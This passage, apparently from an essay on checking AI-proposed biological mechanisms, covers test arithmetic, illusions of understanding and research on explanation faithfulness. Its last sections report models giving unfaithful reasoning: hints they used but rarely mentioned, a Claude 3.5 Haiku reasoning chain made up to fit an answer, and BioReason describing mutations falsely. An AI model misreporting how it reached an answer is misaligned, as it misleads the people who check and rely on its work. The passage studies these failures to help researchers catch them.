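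Adam also chose experiments that would distinguish competing hypotheses, and according to King it then revised the probability of each. A cheap experiment that rules out one hypothesis may be a better start than an expensive one that rules out two. In *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, Hur and Lee (2026) say an automated laboratory can waste resources by running too many rounds of uninformative experiments or by needing an expensive experiment in every round. Fang, Li and colleagues envisage scientists choosing the experiments while an AI keeps a record that links each result to the hypothesis behind it.

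### How much a passed test is worth

Suppose an AI proposes 100 mechanisms, of which 10 are right. In a laboratory test, 80% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones pass. A right mechanism can fail if, for example, the cell compensates for the part the researcher removed.

On average, 8 right mechanisms and 4.5 wrong ones pass. The share of passing mechanisms that are right is

8 / (8 + 4.5) = 64%

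A second test with the same error rates passes 80% of the remaining right ones and 5% of the remaining wrong ones, as long as its errors are independent of the first test's:

6.4 / (6.4 + 0.225) ≈ 97%

The second round needs only 12 or 13 tests, because most of the proposals have already failed. But the two rounds together reject an average of 3.6 of the 10 correct mechanisms, so failing one test isn't always a good reason to abandon a mechanism.

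The improvement from 64% to 97% depends on the two tests being independent. Suppose 3 of the 4.5 wrong mechanisms passed the first test because a reagent harmed some other part of the cell. If the second test uses the same reagent, all 3 will pass again. The other 1.5 passed by chance, and 5% of them, or 0.075, will pass again.

| Stage | Right mechanisms left | Wrong mechanisms left | Share right |
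|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| After one test | 8 | 4.5 | 64% |
| After a second, independent test | 6.4 | 0.225 | 97% |
| After a second test with the same flaw | 6.4 | 3.075 | 68% |

A second test with the same flaw therefore adds only about 4 percentage points, so it is better to use a different method than to repeat the first. For the same reason, 23 papers reporting that MELK knock-down slowed cancer cells or tumours were much weaker evidence than 23 independent tests would have been.

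The result also depends on what share of the proposals are right. If an AI needs 1,000 proposals to produce the same 10 right ones, 49.5 wrong mechanisms will pass the first test along with 8 right ones. Only 14% of the mechanisms that pass will be right, rising to 72% after a second independent test. An AI that produces more ideas of lower average quality can therefore make each successful experiment less convincing.

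Quick checks have the opposite effect. Suppose they remove 50 of the 90 wrong proposals and one right one by mistake. Researchers then have 49 mechanisms to test instead of 100. If the remaining wrong ones still pass 5% of the time, 78% of the mechanisms that pass one test will be right, compared with 64% without the quick checks.

### Readers who overrate their understanding

Several of the easy checks depend on human judgment, and people are poor judges of how well they understand mechanisms. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a study in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 things, including zippers and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question about each and read an expert's explanation. They rated their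 understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before.

People overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. So a mechanism in words may be easier to read than an equation, but readers may also be especially likely to think they understand it when they don't. One precaution is to put the AI's text away and write out the mechanism from memory, including what connects each step to the next.

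*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that the confusion arises partly because "How does this work?" can mean either how to use something or what happens inside it, and people may answer the easier question. For example, a biologist who regularly uses IPTG to switch on a gene might feel that they understand the switch but be unable to say what happens to the repressor.

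*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) argues that AI could make such errors more common. People often mistake access to someone else's knowledge for knowledge of their own. In one experiment the paper cites, participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon said they understood it better themselves, though they had learned nothing about how it worked. Other studies found a similar effect after people searched the internet for explanations.

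Messeri and Crockett describe three illusions that scientists using AI may have:

- They may think they understand a phenomenon in more depth than they do, for example because a model predicts it accurately.
- They may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test.
- They may think an AI has no point of view, or represents all of them, when its training data and developers have shaped its answers.

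The second illusion is a particular danger when an AI supplies both the mechanism and its rivals. If all of them come from the same published papers, ruling out every rival may show only that the mechanism is the best of a narrow group. Asking a biologist from another field for an alternative would help.

Messeri and Crockett base their argument on research in psychology and the history of science, not on measurements of scientists using a system like the Scientist AI. Their concern about prediction without explanation applies less to an AI that provides mechanisms. But they also report that people prefer simple and broad explanations, and that feeling you understand something is a poor guide to whether you do. A Scientist AI that favors short theories might produce explanations that people accept too easily.

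Shiffrin and colleagues think a precise mathematical model that predicts well can strengthen its user's illusion of understanding the causes, whereas Heck thinks formal models help to uncover such illusions. Fitting a model to familiar data can make researchers overconfident, but using it to find conditions under which the explanation should fail can show them what they have missed.

### An experiment with right and wrong AI answers

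Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations help people recognize an AI's mistakes. They had high school graduates judge AI answers to difficult questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

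There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answers. Another also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it produced while working on the problem, and a third saw a summary of this trace. The last two groups saw explanations that a model wrote afterwards, which argued for the answer in one group and gave arguments on both sides in the other.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
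|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their data support this only weakly. Traces mainly increased acceptance of right answers, and overall accuracy was the same with traces as with two-sided arguments. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a difference of 5 or 6 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

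None of the explanations helped much. The best groups reached only 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Biologists should do better when checking mechanisms in their own field, but they would be in a similar position to these participants when an AI proposes a mechanism outside that field.

In an earlier study that Palod and colleagues review, Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, both right and wrong, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on the wrong ones. This supports asking an AI for evidence for each step and for the best case against its mechanism, rather than for a clearer explanation.

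### Whether the prediction rests on the stated mechanism

An AI can also give a sensible mechanism that has little to do with how it reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it correctly describes, in simplified form, the computation that produced the answer.

Faithfulness matters little at first to a biologist who is going to test the mechanism anyway, because whether ABCA1 helps to clear debris doesn't depend on how Robin arrived at the idea. It matters more when the biologist wants to rely on the AI's other predictions without testing them all. If the AI's prediction about ripasudil didn't depend on ABCA1, confirming ABCA1's role would give the biologist little reason to trust the AI's prediction about the next drug.

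Researchers can test faithfulness with interventions, much as they test causes in a cell. They can add a hint to a question, such as a note that an expert favours answer B, and see whether the model mentions the hint when it changes its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models reported relying on such hints less than 20% of the time. Researchers can also trace the computation inside the model. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes how Anthropic did this with an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found cases in which the model had made up a plausible chain of reasoning to support a given answer.

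Reading the text more carefully may not solve the problem. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, studied small language models solving mathematics problems. They stopped a model after each step of its reasoning and let it finish 50 times, to see how the step affected its chance of reaching its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice suggested that it might have made a mistake. The two sentences looked equally important, but the first didn't change the model's chance of reaching that answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. Other language models that read the reasoning identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but far from perfectly.

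The most relevant evidence for biology comes from *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* (Fang, Fesser and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models that combine language with data on DNA, proteins or cells. One of them, BioReason, receives a numerical summary of the DNA and text about the gene and its pathway, and predicts which disease a mutation causes. In its explanation, it first states which letter of the DNA has changed, then reasons from the gene to the disease.

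When the researchers shuffled the DNA sequence, BioReason's accuracy stayed at 84.7%, although 7% of its answers changed. When they paired the DNA of one case with the text of another, its answer matched the text in 97.9% of these conflicts. Its explanations were also often false. On a set of new questions, it correctly identified only 7.2% of single-letter substitutions, and all 145 of its responses gave the change as T to C.

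BioReason's diagnoses were highly accurate and its explanations orderly, but the first step of each explanation, a description of the mutation, was usually wrong and contributed little to the prediction. A biologist who checked only the diagnosis would have missed this error and might have thought BioReason had worked out the disease from the mutation. Checking the description against the DNA would have revealed the error.

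A related model, BioReason-Pro, sometimes discussed a protein function in its reasoning and then left it out of its final answer. But when a protein's name conflicted with its sequence, Prot2Text-V2, a model that describes what proteins do, followed the sequence in 97% of cases. A model can therefore use biological data, but researchers have to test each one to see whether it does.

Fang, Fesser and colleagues also tried to fix BioReason by training it to identify the changed letters. It then got 67% of them right on the new questions, but most of those questions involved DNA it had seen in training. On unfamiliar DNA it got about 15% right, compared with 11% for always giving the most common answer. Its disease predictions still hardly depended on the DNA. Shuffling the sequence cut its accuracy on the changed letters by 55 percentage points, but its accuracy on the disease by only 2.

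So training an AI to state a step correctly may not make its conclusion depend on that step. The Scientist AI's consistency check targets that dependence more directly.

A faithful explanation can still be wrong. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured the faithfulness of several language models' reasoning and found no consistently clear connection with whether their answers were correct.
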